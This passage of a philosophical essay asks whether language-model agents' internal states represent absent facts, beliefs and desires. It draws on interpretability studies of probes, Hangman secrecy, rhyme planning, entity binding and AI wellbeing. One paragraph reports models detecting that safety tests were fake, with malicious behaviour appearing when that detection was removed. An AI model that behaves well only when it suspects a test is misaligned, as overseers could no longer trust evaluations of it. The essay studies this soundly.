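In another experiment, the researchers kept only the instructions, the task and the two latest rounds of messages and tool results, about 26% of the original text. The AUC fell from 0.829 to 0.776 for compression, but only from 0.780 to 0.761 for recall. When they put back selected older steps as text, bringing the input to 66% of its original length, the AUC for compression recovered fully, to 0.832, and the AUC for recall rose slightly, to 0.769.

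In the recall result, the model computed its activations afresh from the shortened text, so the signal must have come from what remained and not from a preserved memory of the deleted history. Similarly, someone who opens a novel at page 200 can tell that they need to know who Martha is, though they have no memory of her. A state like this may be about missing evidence in a thin sense, since it indicates that something absent is needed. That doesn't show that it carries any of the missing content, as the shoe pattern would have to at step 7.

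The agents' performance also suggests that they depend on retrieving old text. Wang and colleagues built a system that summarizes old steps and later retrieves the summaries. The full system scored 70.0 on a set of office, programming, security and web tasks, compared with 63.7 without retrieval.

On the weak reading, the probe results show little. A probe will sometimes indicate a need for recall when there is none, but this would count as the model's error only if the model used the probed state as a sign that it needed recall. Wang and colleagues describe their claims as predictive, not causal. Their working system uses separate classifiers on the activations of Qwen3.5-9B to decide when to compress the history of agents that run on other models. It does not use the recall probe for retrieval.

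### A secret word

An agent hosting a game of Hangman has to choose a word, keep it secret, and tell the player which letters are in it. If its input contains only the public dialogue, it has no text to read the word from. Baldelli, Parviz and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that such an agent can't guarantee both secrecy and consistency.

Let H be the dialogue so far, x the player's next guess and y the agent's reply. If the agent has access only to the public dialogue, it draws its reply from a distribution

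y ~ π(· | H, x)

Suppose the player has established the pattern "c_t" and now guesses "a". The right answer is yes if the secret word is "cat" and no if it is "cot". But H and x are the same in both cases, so the distribution of replies is the same too, and it can't be right for both words.

The argument works only if the agent could have chosen different words after the same dialogue, an assumption the stated theorem leaves out. An agent that always chose "cat" would give consistent replies, even though the dialogue alone would leave "cot" and "cut" open. A language model could also avoid the problem by letting its choice depend on the wording of the player's first message. A token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the activations at the model's first reply stay the same at every later turn. If they encoded a word, attention could retrieve it throughout the game.

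Baldelli and colleagues' experiment suggests that current models don't do this reliably. After four turns, they split each game into branches. In one branch, they asked the agent to reveal its word. In each of five others, they asked whether its word was a particular one, either the revealed word or one of four alternatives that also fitted the dialogue. To pass, the agent had to confirm the revealed word and reject the alternatives, without having given the word away earlier. An agent that answered yes or no at random would pass about 3% of the time.

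| Share of 50 games passed | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public dialogue only | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| All earlier reasoning kept | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| Short private note, rewritten every turn | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |

The models could evidently play the game when they had somewhere to write the word. In the dialogue-only condition, the researchers discarded the model's reasoning after each turn, along with any word it had chosen there. Four existing memory systems, which store and retrieve facts from the conversation, passed at most 14% of the games. In a second game, where the agent played a patient with a hidden illness, keeping the reasoning helped some models much less. Qwen3 32B passed only 16% of those games, mainly because it tended to reveal the diagnosis.

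These tests measure behaviour, so they can't show what the activations contained, but they do bear on the strong reading. The secret was absent from the public dialogue, but in the successful conditions it was in the model's input as text that the player couldn't see. The agent as a whole kept a secret, as a person can with a note in their pocket. Many working agents also have such text in their input, since harnesses such as Codex's add past reasoning to the transcript.

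The failures are also poor evidence of decoupling on the weak reading. Without its reasoning, GPT-OSS 120B often confirmed several of the suggested words. The model may have kept no trace of a secret and made up each answer, which is at least as likely as its having false memories of the secret. A probe could help decide between these explanations if it could identify the word from the activations at the first reply. Researchers could then check whether the same word was still decodable after each guess and whether it predicted the answers.

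### A rhyme chosen in advance

A 2025 Anthropic study of how the company's model, Claude, writes the second line of a rhyming couplet gives better evidence of states about absent things. In one couplet, the first line ended with "grab it" and Claude ended the second with "starving rabbit". The researchers found that features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. They had guessed that Claude wrote word by word with little forethought until it had to find a rhyme.

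When they then suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit", as TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports. When they suppressed the feature for words that rhyme with "it", the line ended with "jaguar". They also inserted features for other final words in a sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases, often rewriting the rest of the line to fit. For example, inserting "green" changed a line about a peaceful night into one about a meadow.

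The model couldn't have been rereading the word "rabbit", which wasn't in the text yet. It could have worked the word out from "carrot" and "grab it", but any state about the future has to draw on something in the present. So the result supports the strong reading for future steps. By Wheeler's definition, the case would be even clearer if researchers showed that the same features usually respond to text about rabbits and that training shaped them to activate without such text.

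Gallagher could object that the state is steering the line, just as the emulator steers a reach, so the model isn't imagining anything offline. That seems correct, but it matters less here. The emulator predicts the next moment of a movement from constant feedback about that same movement. The "rabbit" features affect the words leading up to one the model hasn't written yet, and the model gets no feedback about that word until it writes it.

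The weak reading fits this case badly. If the model plans to end a line on "rabbit" and the line ends on "habit", the plan has failed, but it isn't a false statement about the line. If the features have any content, it may be closer to an instruction than to a description, and Rowlands's test of getting the world wrong was made for states that track something.

A line of verse is also much shorter than an agent's task. In the shoe case, researchers could look for a state at step 3 that corresponds to a plan to press "refund" at step 7. If that state is a real plan, changing it to "exchange" should alter the steps in between. For example, the agent might look up the available sizes before it reached either button.

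### Content that stays unspoken

An agent may also have content in its activations that never appears in its reasoning or its replies. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for it with a method they call the Jacobian lens. They measure how a small change to the activations at one layer would affect the final layer, at the same token and all later ones, and average this over 1,000 prompts:

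J = E[∂h_final / ∂h]

Here h is an activation vector at the chosen layer, h_final is one at the last layer, and E is the average. Multiplying a new activation vector by J estimates its typical effect on the last layer, and the model's output weights turn this estimate into a score for every word or piece of a word. The activations generally dispose the model to produce the highest-scoring words, now or later, even if it doesn't produce them in this case.

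When asked to count to five and introspect deeply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the numbers from one to five. Meanwhile, the lens showed words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" in the middle layers. It also showed "halfway" and "done" there, which were in neither the prompt nor the reply. In the last few layers, the next word of the output replaced these words.

This is good evidence that a model can hold content without writing it down, but it doesn't show that the content is about something absent. The numbers already written show how far the count has got, and the request to introspect is still in the prompt, so the model could recompute both kinds of content at every token. Gurnee and colleagues also note that the information sharing they observe happens within a single pass through the layers, whereas theories of a similar workspace in the brain rely on signals that circulate. Their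 result therefore gives no reason to think that anything in the activations persists from one tool call to the next without the transcript.

The unspoken content seems to affect what the model does. Suppressing the part of the activations that the lens picks out left the model's writing fluent but impaired more complex reasoning that it had to do without writing it out. In some safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", as if the model had detected that the situation wasn't real. Removing these representations sometimes led to malicious behaviour that had not appeared before.

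That finding suggests a way to test the weak reading. Suppose an agent trained in a mock shop starts work in a real one, but its activations still indicate "fake", and it takes less care with the customer's money as a result. If removing that state made the agent careful again, the state would have been decoupled from the facts in the way Rowlands describes. The researchers' tests were artificial, so "fake" was accurate in them.

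Another of their experiments is closer to Gallagher's example of imagining something one will never do. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even when nobody interrupted it, and the lens showed words such as "honest" and "integrity" in those situations. Removing these representations largely reversed the improvement. The model was apparently using states associated with a reply it would have given if interrupted. It never gave that reply, so it could not have reread it. It is harder to tell whether the states were about the unspoken reply or only about honesty.

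## Combination: from single states to beliefs and desires

A state that records the open window isn't enough to determine which button to press, because the right choice also depends on what the customer wants. Suppose the shop allows exchanges at any time.

| | Customer prefers a refund | Customer prefers an exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Window open | Refund | Exchange |
| Window closed | Exchange | Exchange |

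Under Rowlands's combinatorial constraint, a representation must belong to a wider framework. At a minimum, the shoe pattern must work together with whatever state carries the customer's preference. If researchers switched the pattern from "closed" to "open", the agent should press a different button for a customer who prefers a refund but the same button as before for one who prefers an exchange.

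That test is too easy to pass by itself. A gun's parts also determine the result jointly, since it fires only if the safety catch is off and someone pulls the trigger. To exclude a firing pin, the constraint must require that one state can combine with many others, including some it never occurred with in training, and have a different, appropriate effect each time. For example, the "open" pattern should also help produce an answer when the customer asks about the deadline, and a warning when she wants to think it over for a month.

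The model must also keep track of which properties belong to which thing, which is called binding. Suppose the customer has ordered shoes and a jacket, and she can still return the shoes for a refund but not the jacket. The activations could indicate "shoes", "jacket", "open" and "closed" without indicating which item's return window is open.

### Binding properties to things

Researchers tried to decode whole facts before anyone knew how models bind objects to their properties. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) describes using probes on two older models, BART and T5, to classify the truth of propositions such as "the second beaker holds a certain amount of a coloured liquid".

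Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed a mechanism. They gave a model short texts stating, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then asked about one of them. They suggested that the model marks the members of each pair with matching tags, much as a cloakroom attendant pins one half of a numbered ticket to a coat and hands over the other half. In their notation, the activations for a person e and a country a in pair number k are

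Γ_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

Γ_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here f_E(e) and f_A(a) are vectors for the person and the country themselves, and b_E(k) and b_A(k) are the tags. To answer a question about Alice, the model searches for the country whose tag matches hers.

Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over many texts, then used it to swap the tags on the two countries. Accuracy on the two questions fell from 0.99 and 1.00 to 0.00 and 0.03. Swapping the tags on the two people had almost the same effect. When they swapped both sets of tags, so that the original pairs matched again, accuracy returned to 0.97 and 0.99. If the edits had merely damaged the model, adding the second edit would not have restored its accuracy.

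Feng and other colleagues built on this in 2024 with propositional probes. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) describes these probes as extracting explicit logical propositions from activations. In the shoe case, such a probe would output something like "window(shoes, open)", while an ordinary probe would output only "open".

Dai and colleagues studied texts that state several facts about each person, such as where Jose was born and where he lives now. In a middle layer of Llama3-8B, they found a small set of directions in which the activations for the answers form a rough grid. One direction follows the order in which the text introduces the people, and another follows the order of the relations. When they moved an activation along the grid, the model's output shifted from the original answer towards the one in the neighbouring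 cell. An agent with such a grid could keep track of the return window, price and delivery date of several orders without mixing up which belongs to which.

Longer lists are harder for models. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models, mostly on lists of 20 groups, each linking things such as a person and a drink. The models could find an answer by its group's position in the list, as earlier studies had proposed, but position determined the answer reliably only near the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for about 20% of the behaviour of the small Gemma model examined most closely, and many other answers came from nearby groups. The models also used the word in the question to find its partner, and used a direct pointer to the answer. A simulation combining all three methods matched the Gemma model's answer probabilities with a similarity of about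 0.95, where 1 is perfect. A simulation using position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than giving every answer the same probability.

This suggests that an agent reading a page of 20 orders might attach the ninth order's return window to the tenth. It would then refund the wrong order, even though it represented each order and each return window correctly.

A model can also hold a bound fact in a place it doesn't draw on for some questions about that fact. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of a series of characters. While the model processed one character, a probe could decode both that character's trait and the previous character's trait from the same activations, in largely separate directions. The model used the information about the previous character to work out who came after whom. But to answer whether anyone was tall, or what the tall character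 was called, it used the tall character's own tokens, and changing the information stored at the next character had virtually no effect. A researcher who found "shoes: open" among the tokens about the jacket could easily conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the agent relies on it there.

### When the facts change

An agent's bindings have to change as it works, because shops send corrections and the agent alters orders. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied a simple change. In their task, box R contains a rabbit, box S a sock and box T a toy. They then tell the model to swap the contents of R and S, and ask it what R contains.

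Oh and Demberg's interventions on Gemma and Llama models suggest that a model keeps the original pairs and applies the swap only when a question requires it, rather than updating all the boxes as soon as it processes the swap. When asked about R, the model uses the swap sentence to get to S, then retrieves "sock" from the place where the text first mentioned it. In one Gemma model, 38 of the 672 attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention) were enough to answer correctly 89% of the time, compared with 34% for random sets of 38 heads.

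*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports that probes on the much larger Llama-3.1-70B didn't consistently find the full state of the boxes in its activations either. A failed probe is only weak evidence that the information is absent, but this result is consistent with those of the interventions.

If agents work this way, an email saying that the shoe window has closed may not produce a "shoes: closed" state when it arrives. The model might assemble that fact only at step 7. Until then, the outdated state would remain, with the correction stored separately. This works as well as updating the state, provided that the model uses the correction every time.

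Whether states recombine seems to depend on training. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small models to continue sequences with the pattern ABA or ABB. They then edited the activations that mark a token's role as A or B, and counted how often the model switched to the other pattern. The edit almost never worked in models trained on 200 examples, and always worked in models trained on 100,000 or more. In another experiment, they restricted some tokens to a single role during training. When every token was restricted, the models still did almost perfectly on ordinary tests, but the edit hardly ever switched them. Of these models, those with a small vocabulary also failed when tested with the tokens' roles reversed.

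A mock shop could create the same problem. If nearly every customer with an open window wanted a refund, an agent could earn full rewards by treating "open" as a cue to press the refund button, without ever learning to combine it with a preference.

None of these binding experiments used an agent that calls tools. Bogdan and Lindsey came closest, with dialogues in which a user and an assistant take turns describing characters. But Feng and Steinhardt's swap would work well with a tool-using agent. Researchers could swap the tags on the shoes and the jacket in the agent's activations, then ask it to get as much money back as it can. If it requested a refund for the jacket and an exchange for the shoes, the bound facts would be driving its actions.

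### What turns a proposition into a belief

Even a perfect propositional probe wouldn't show whether "the shoe window is open" is something the agent accepts, something it is trying to bring about, or something the customer has claimed. Feng and Steinhardt write that a model "believes" a text when it answers accordingly, but they call this purely a matter of notation. Bogdan and Lindsey's dialogues don't supply the distinction, because the researchers found no slot reserved for what the assistant, as opposed to the user, had said.

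The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed a research programme, propositional interpretability, that would fill this gap. It aims to describe an AI system in terms of propositional attitudes, which are attitudes towards propositions, such as belief, desire and degrees of confidence. One of its main challenges is what he calls thought logging, which means keeping a running record of a system's attitudes. For the shoe agent, the log might contain a belief at step 3 that the window is open, a lasting desire that the customer get her money back, and an intention at step 7 to press "refund".

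Tools make such a log easier to check. The harness records every page and call, so researchers can see whether an entry changes when the evidence arrives and whether it predicts what the agent does next. Tools also help researchers distinguish a desire from a state that only triggers an action. If the refund button doesn't work, an agent that wants the refund should look for another route, such as writing to the shop. A state that only triggers the click wouldn't lead it to do that.

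Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* sets four standards for belief, and each takes a slightly different form in an agent.

| Standard | What it requires of the internal state | What tools add |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is generally right where the model has good evidence | The agent can collect evidence, for example by reloading the page |
| Coherence | It respects logic, so the window isn't both open and closed | Researchers can compare messages with actions, such as telling the customer she is too late and then requesting a refund |
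| Uniformity | It marks truth in the same way across subjects | It should also do so across sources, including screenshots, tool results and the agent's notes |
| Use | The model relies on it to produce its output | The output includes clicks and edits as well as assertions |

The shoe pattern may do worst on uniformity. It concerns return windows, whereas Herrmann and Levinstein are looking for a general way that a model marks what it takes to be true. Such a marker might not extend across an agent's sources. For example, Li, Fan and Zhuang's probe for planted instructions, which was trained on text, did no better than chance on banners. Use is also hard to establish. Even the study of the belief–action gap required an estimate of the agent's values to determine whether the agent acted on its beliefs.

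In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein report that Herrmann and Levinstein consider the evidence for beliefs in language models inconclusive. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves argue that models have robust internal representations, because the models' internal states carry information, affect output, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from selection in training. But they leave open whether models also have the stable dispositions to act that belief and desire require.

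The first part is more convincing for Othello-GPT, one of Goldstein and Levinstein's main examples, than for agents, where the successful interventions have mostly changed states close to the agent's action. On the second part, they think tool use provides striking new evidence. Programming agents divide a goal into smaller ones, write code, run tests and revise their plans when something fails, and it seems natural to describe all of this in terms of beliefs and desires.

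Goldstein and Levinstein also give three reasons for caution. Users set an agent's goals, each session starts without memories of the last, and training may produce only shallow tendencies that vary with the prompt. The first seems weak, since an employee can come to want something because a manager asked for it. The second limits how long an agent's beliefs last, but a short-lived belief is still a belief. The third is more serious, because an agent that stops pursuing the refund when the customer rewords her request doesn't seem to have wanted it. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each session might count as a separate agent with its own desires. That would explain differences between sessions, but not a goal that disappears partway through a session.

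### Beliefs written in English

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) reaches a bolder conclusion by looking at what agents write down. Its main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident combines a language model with a program that records the resident's observations as English sentences in a "memory stream". The program retrieves the sentences that the model rates as important and relevant, and the model uses them to draw general conclusions and plan the day. One resident started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited everyone in town, asked what activities they would like, and included their answers in the plan.

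According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, the best candidate for a belief in such an agent is a declarative sentence in its memory stream, and the best candidate for a desire is a sentence beginning "You desire that". They then apply the main theories of belief and desire.

On dispositionalism, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. The stored sentences give the resident such dispositions. On interpretationism, a system has the beliefs and desires that make the best sense of its behaviour, and the goal of a party connects conversations that would otherwise have little in common. Neither theory requires any particular internal structure, so on either one we can find out what the resident wants without using a probe.

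The argument applies less directly to an agent like Codex. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reserve the term "language agent" for systems built much like Smallville's, where the program stores beliefs and goals and determines what role each plays. In an ordinary transcript, "the window is open" might come from the shop, a mistaken customer, or an attacker, so the sentence can appear there without the agent believing it.

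Another objection is that the sentences may not cause the agent's behaviour. The evidence is mixed. In Okcu and colleagues' mazes, transplanted reasoning usually changed the favoured move, but Claude's planned rhyme shaped a line of verse before the rhyming word appeared in the text. Even in Smallville, a sentence has no effect when the program fails to retrieve it.

For a dispositionalist, this objection casts more doubt on what carries the belief than on whether the belief exists. A resident that organises the party because of some state in the model's activations still has the dispositions that count as wanting a party, and the sentence only describes them. But if the sentence is "You desire a party" and the resident never does anything about it, the same theory implies that it has no such desire.

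Representationalists hold that a belief or desire requires an inner state with the right content and role, so the agent's internal states matter more to them. They could test whether a stored sentence is a belief by rewriting it. If it is, changing "the shoe window is open" to "closed" in the agent's notes should change which button the agent clicks, what it tells the customer and any plan that depended on the refund. If only the button changed, the sentence would be closer to an instruction.

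### From desires to wellbeing

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use these beliefs and desires to argue that some existing agents have wellbeing, meaning that things can be good or bad for them. On one leading theory, an agent is better off when it gets what it wants. If the Smallville resident really wants a successful party, a successful party is good for it. They also consider theories based on pleasure and on lists of goods. They don't claim to have proved their conclusion, but think the uncertainty alone should change how people treat such systems.

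Many people would reply that nothing can be good or bad for a system unless it is phenomenally conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system. A lack of consciousness could also block the argument earlier, because some philosophers require consciousness for belief and desire. On Eric Schwitzgebel's view, a believer is disposed to have certain experiences as well as to behave in certain ways, so an agent without experience would be at most a borderline believer. On the hedonic theory of desire, to want something to be true is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems true, so an agent that can't feel anything has no desires.

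Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that someone might act purely from duty, with a desire that involves no pleasure. This reply succeeds against the hedonic theory. They add that if aliens visited, people could know that the aliens had beliefs without knowing whether they were conscious. This doesn't show that belief can exist without consciousness, because people can know that a glass contains water without knowing that it contains hydrogen, even though all water contains hydrogen.

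Wellbeing might require consciousness even if desires don't, and on the dispositional theories it is hard to avoid requiring something beyond desire. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that on these theories a simple program trained by reward could have beliefs, if it responded to changes around it in ways that promoted its goal. Such a program would presumably have desires too. If satisfying a desire were enough for wellbeing, reaching the exit would be good for a maze-solving program. Anyone who finds that absurd has to explain what the Smallville resident has that the maze program lacks. More elaborate plans don't seem to be the right kind of difference, because they make a system better at getting what it wants without explaining why getting it would be good for the system.

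## Whether the representational description explains anything

Even if the shoe pattern passed all the earlier tests, calling it a representation would add nothing to the explanation of the click if the pattern's causes and effects explained it equally well.

According to Gallagher, Rowlands holds that anything that meets the five constraints is representational, but that it is a representation only if it also helps to explain behaviour by producing or guiding it. Rowlands thinks deeds fail this explanatory constraint because they are themselves behaviour. For example, the movement of a cricketer's fingers is part of the catch and so doesn't explain it.

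Gallagher replies that part of a behaviour can help to explain the whole. For example, a cricketer may have dropped the ball because of the way his fingers were pointing. If so, deeds meet the extra condition, and Rowlands, by his own reasoning, would have to call them representations after all. Gallagher doesn't think they are representations either. He thinks they explain success and failure as parts of a changing relation between body and ball.

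Gallagher is right about parts and wholes, so Rowlands's reason for the distinction fails. But the example also shows how easy the constraint is to meet. The position of the fingers explains why the ball fell, whether or not that position misrepresented the ball's path. The shoe pattern also meets the constraint if switching it changes which button the agent clicks, but a gun's firing pin helps to explain the shot in the same way. It remains open whether adding that the pattern is about the return window explains the click any better.

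### Standing in for an explanation

Gallagher doubts that representational descriptions explain anything. He suspects that representation is at best "a scientific abstraction that stands in for an explanation". Someone who says that the agent pressed "refund" because it represented the refund window as open still has to describe how the page produced the internal pattern and how that pattern affected the click. Gallagher thinks that once they have done so, the word "representation" adds nothing. Hutto and Myin (2014), in *Neural representations not needed*, similarly reject Colombo's claim that neural representations have unique value in explaining compliance with social norms.

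But a complete causal account doesn't always make a more general one redundant. Even if we knew how every car on a motorway had moved, we would still learn something from hearing that someone was late because of a traffic jam, since we could also infer who else was probably late.

Rowlands sees little use in asking whether cognition in general involves representations, and complains that "representation" has come to mean too many things to too many people. It seems better to ask what a particular attribution of content adds to a particular explanation.

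In the shoe case, a researcher could avoid the word "represent" by calling the pattern P and recording that P leads to "refund" when the customer wants one. This rule applies at every shop, so generality alone is no reason to mention content. But we can't use the rule to predict when P will occur at a shop nobody has studied. If P is about the return window, it should occur whenever the agent has good evidence that the window is open, however the shop words it. The agent should also make mistakes where the evidence is misleading. If these predictions are right, describing P by its content lets us predict something we couldn't predict from the list of known causes.

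### The argument from look-up tables

Yetman gives a four-premise argument that some behaviour of language models already calls for representational explanation. His opponents think that a model is in effect an enormous look-up table, a list of inputs paired with outputs, and that it retrieves its answers instead of working them out.

- A look-up table fails on inputs unlike the ones it contains. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 doesn't give the answer to 13 × 12.
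- Some language models succeed on inputs unlike their training data.
- So these models don't rely only on look-up.
- The only other serious explanation is that they process representations.

For the second premise, Yetman returns to Othello-GPT. Kenneth Li and colleagues retrained the model on data that left out a quarter of the game tree, the branching set of possible games. On ordinary games, 99.98% of the retrained model's moves were legal, compared with 99.99% for the original model at its best.

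Yetman also cites an experiment by Patel and Pavlick. They gave a language model 60 examples that paired colour names with numerical colour codes, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the researchers paired names and codes at random. They then rotated the colour space, so that each code had a new name but the relations between the colours stayed the same. The model scored 36% on this version, though it should have done worse if it had memorised the usual pairs.

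The Othello result is strong evidence that the model does not rely on a table of memorised games. The colour result is weaker evidence because the model usually failed, though the scoring was so strict that "wine" would have counted as wrong if the expected answer was "dark red".

A defender of look-up could propose a looser table that groups similar inputs. A translator that has stored the French for "kitten" could then handle "kitty", because the words share several pairs of letters. Yetman replies that such groups are themselves learned representations of the input. This reply makes his conclusion much less interesting. It comes close to calling every causal step between input and output a representation, which is what he complains machine-learning researchers do. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes sceptics who think that models succeed by interpolating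 between memorised examples. They could accept Yetman's conclusion without changing their minds about anything important.

The fourth premise is the weakest, because a model could also rely on rules of thumb. Millière and Buckner report evidence that Othello-GPT uses a large collection of local, sometimes conflicting rules instead of one consistent method for working out the board. Yetman accepts that someone can act in line with a rule of thumb without representing anything. He thinks such rules usually explain less robust behaviour, but adds that robustness depends on which environments we consider. An agent that pressed "refund" whenever it saw a green label would be robust across shops built from one template but useless elsewhere. By this standard, whether we need a representation to explain the agent's behaviour depends partly on which shops we include.

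Yetman also argues that representations unify explanations. In an example he takes from Shea, a squirrel can reach a bird feeder under many conditions. A purely physical explanation would differ each time, but if the squirrel represents the feeder and the space around it, one explanation covers all the cases. Yetman admits that unity isn't enough, since "what happens, happens" covers everything. The squirrel might instead reach the feeder by continually correcting its course, and that explanation would be just as unified.

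### The agent and the website as one system

Early in the paper, Yetman mentions that organisms can control their behaviour through continuous feedback between perception and action. He doesn't return to this possibility when he says that look-up has no other serious competitors. This hardly matters for Othello-GPT, which only continues a list of moves. It matters more for a browser agent, which acts on a website and gets a response.

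A dynamical account treats the model, the transcript and the website as one coupled system, and explains behaviour by how the state of the whole system changes. Let c be the transcript, w the state of the website and a the agent's action. At each step t,

a_t ~ π(· | c_t)

w_{t+1} = F(w_t, a_t)

c_{t+1} = c_t + a_t + o(w_{t+1})

Here π is the model with its fixed weights, F is the website's software, o is what the site displays, and the plus signs mean adding text or images to the end of the transcript. No term in these equations stands for a representation.

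The usual objection to such accounts, from Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio, is that creatures also deal with things that are absent or have no single recognisable signal. These tasks seem to require something inside the creature that stands in for the missing thing. Facchin answers in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge* that the surroundings usually supply the information even when the thing itself doesn't. A first-time visitor to Milan can get from the airport to the cathedral, about 60 km away, by following signs and metro maps. Expert bartenders line up glasses in the order of the drinks so they don't have to remember it. Robots with no memory store have solved mazes by using their position relative to the walls.

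This argument is even stronger for browser agents than for people, because nearly everything that lasts from one step to the next is in the transcript or on the site. Designers also label buttons and write error messages to guide customers. If the agent opens the delivery page by mistake, it will probably find a link to returns there, and if it asks for a refund too late, the shop's refusal may direct it to an exchange. It can complete the task from many starting points, at shops that look quite different, because the links and messages on each site keep correcting its course. This gives a unified explanation of the agent's robust behaviour, which is what Yetman wanted representations to provide.

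The dynamical account also predicts that agents will do worse when websites give uninformative errors or the harness deletes useful history. Some evidence fits this. Models that played Hangman well with a written note mostly failed without one. In Okcu and colleagues' mazes, rewriting the agent's reasoning affected its moves much more than editing its activations did.

Facchin considers the objection that someone still has to read the signs, but says that answering it isn't his task, since he claims only that Clark and Toribio's challenge fails, not that there are no representations. He puts the burden of proof on those who posit them. He also notes that a simple device can respond to very different inputs, as the firing rate of a car's spark plugs depends on both the pedals and the cruise control. This example helps only a little with an agent, because engineers chose the few inputs that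 affect a spark plug, whereas an agent may have to respond to "You have until Friday to send these back" and "30-day returns" with the same click, at a shop it has never visited.

The feedback loop between the agent and the site can't explain how the agent chooses an action. If researchers stop the run at step 7 and give the model one fixed transcript, the model still chooses a button, even though it gets no further feedback from the site. The equations represent that choice with the policy π but don't describe how the model makes it.

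A supporter of the dynamical account could add the activations to π as further variables. The result might not compete with a representational account. In a passage Gallagher quotes, Clark and Grush say that the brain's emulator can be viewed both as representational and as a small dynamical system linked to a larger one, and that the question is which description is more useful.

### Starting from behaviour

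In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) doubt that researchers can identify a model's beliefs from its internal features. Researchers commonly find a feature, compare it with a list of things that beliefs do, and conclude that the model has a belief if the feature matches. Friedman and Duede think the methods behind this procedure are "too fragile". For example, Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to separate true statements from false ones in a model's activations, with accuracies from 72% to 97%, but some of the probes did worse than chance on negated versions of the same statements. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that later probes generalise better.

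Their main worry is that a probe for truth may detect acceptance rather than belief. Acceptance is the philosopher Michael Bratman's term for treating a claim as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across settings, whereas what someone accepts can change with the practical stakes. Both guide action, so a probe is unlikely to distinguish them. For example, an agent that requests a refund when a failed request has no penalty may accept that the refund window is open without believing it. To tell the two apart, researchers could raise the stakes while leaving the evidence unchanged, for instance by having the shop withdraw its exchange offer after a failed refund request.

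Friedman and Duede take their remedy from a 2017 paper by Krakauer and colleagues, who argued that neuroscientists need to study behaviour before they can make sense of neural circuits. Research on weakly electric fish is an example. These fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field they produce. Researchers had studied the fish's responses by applying signals to the whole body. When they observed the fish catching prey, they learned that whole-body signals are mostly communication from other fish, while prey produces narrower signals. They then applied narrow signals and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

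For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the training and standing instructions, the prompts, the tools and the history in the transcript. One of their examples is an experiment by Geng and colleagues, who asked models about issues such as banning single-use plastics and then had them choose between single-use and reusable utensils. After the models debated an issue or read about it, both their stated views and their choices shifted. The researchers found this without examining any activations.

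This is useful to know before deploying an agent, but it doesn't explain the shift. The models may have reconsidered the issue, or they may only have continued in a way that fit the existing transcript. Friedman and Duede also concede that behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another. They regard this as proper caution, but it is a serious limitation for browser agents, which often have to use new websites.

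Millière and Buckner's survey offers interpretability researchers the best reply to Friedman and Duede, though it wasn't written as one. They point out that models can give the right answers for the wrong reasons, so behaviour is ambiguous too. For example, a model might complete "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" because it has identified the subject, or because it has used a shortcut that happens to work. Researchers can rule out some shortcuts by choosing test sentences carefully, and changing the model's activations helps to rule out others. When researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's activations, it got worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. Millière and Buckner therefore recommend combining controlled behavioural tests with interventions.

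The test for acceptance shows why both are necessary. An agent that stops requesting refunds when the stakes rise may have stopped accepting that the window is open, or it may have kept the same moderately confident belief and become more careful, as a sensible person would. The two agents behave alike, but a well-tested probe could help distinguish them, because the shoe pattern should change in the first and stay the same in the second.

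Friedman and Duede can accept much of this. They think interpretability is part of the explanation, but not the largest part. Millière and Buckner's survey also describes a bolder behaviour-first position. Cappelen and Dever argue that if a model answers questions, we can infer that it has the beliefs and intentions that answering requires. Friedman and Duede would mostly set aside the question of mental states.

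Millière and Buckner think that even a successful probe and intervention could show only that a state passes on an effect, making it a "mere causal mediator", unless something such as its training history also gives the state a standard of correctness. Gallagher agrees that actions can succeed or fail by some standard, but thinks a dynamical account can explain this without representations.

### A test on unfamiliar websites

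If the shoe pattern's content helps explain the agent's choices, it should help predict them at shops that researchers didn't use to identify the pattern. Researchers could train a probe for the pattern at one shop, find an edit that switches it there, and then apply both, unchanged, at shops with different wording, layouts and policies. Some of these shops should have out-of-date notices or require the agent to work out deadlines from dates, so that it sometimes makes mistakes.

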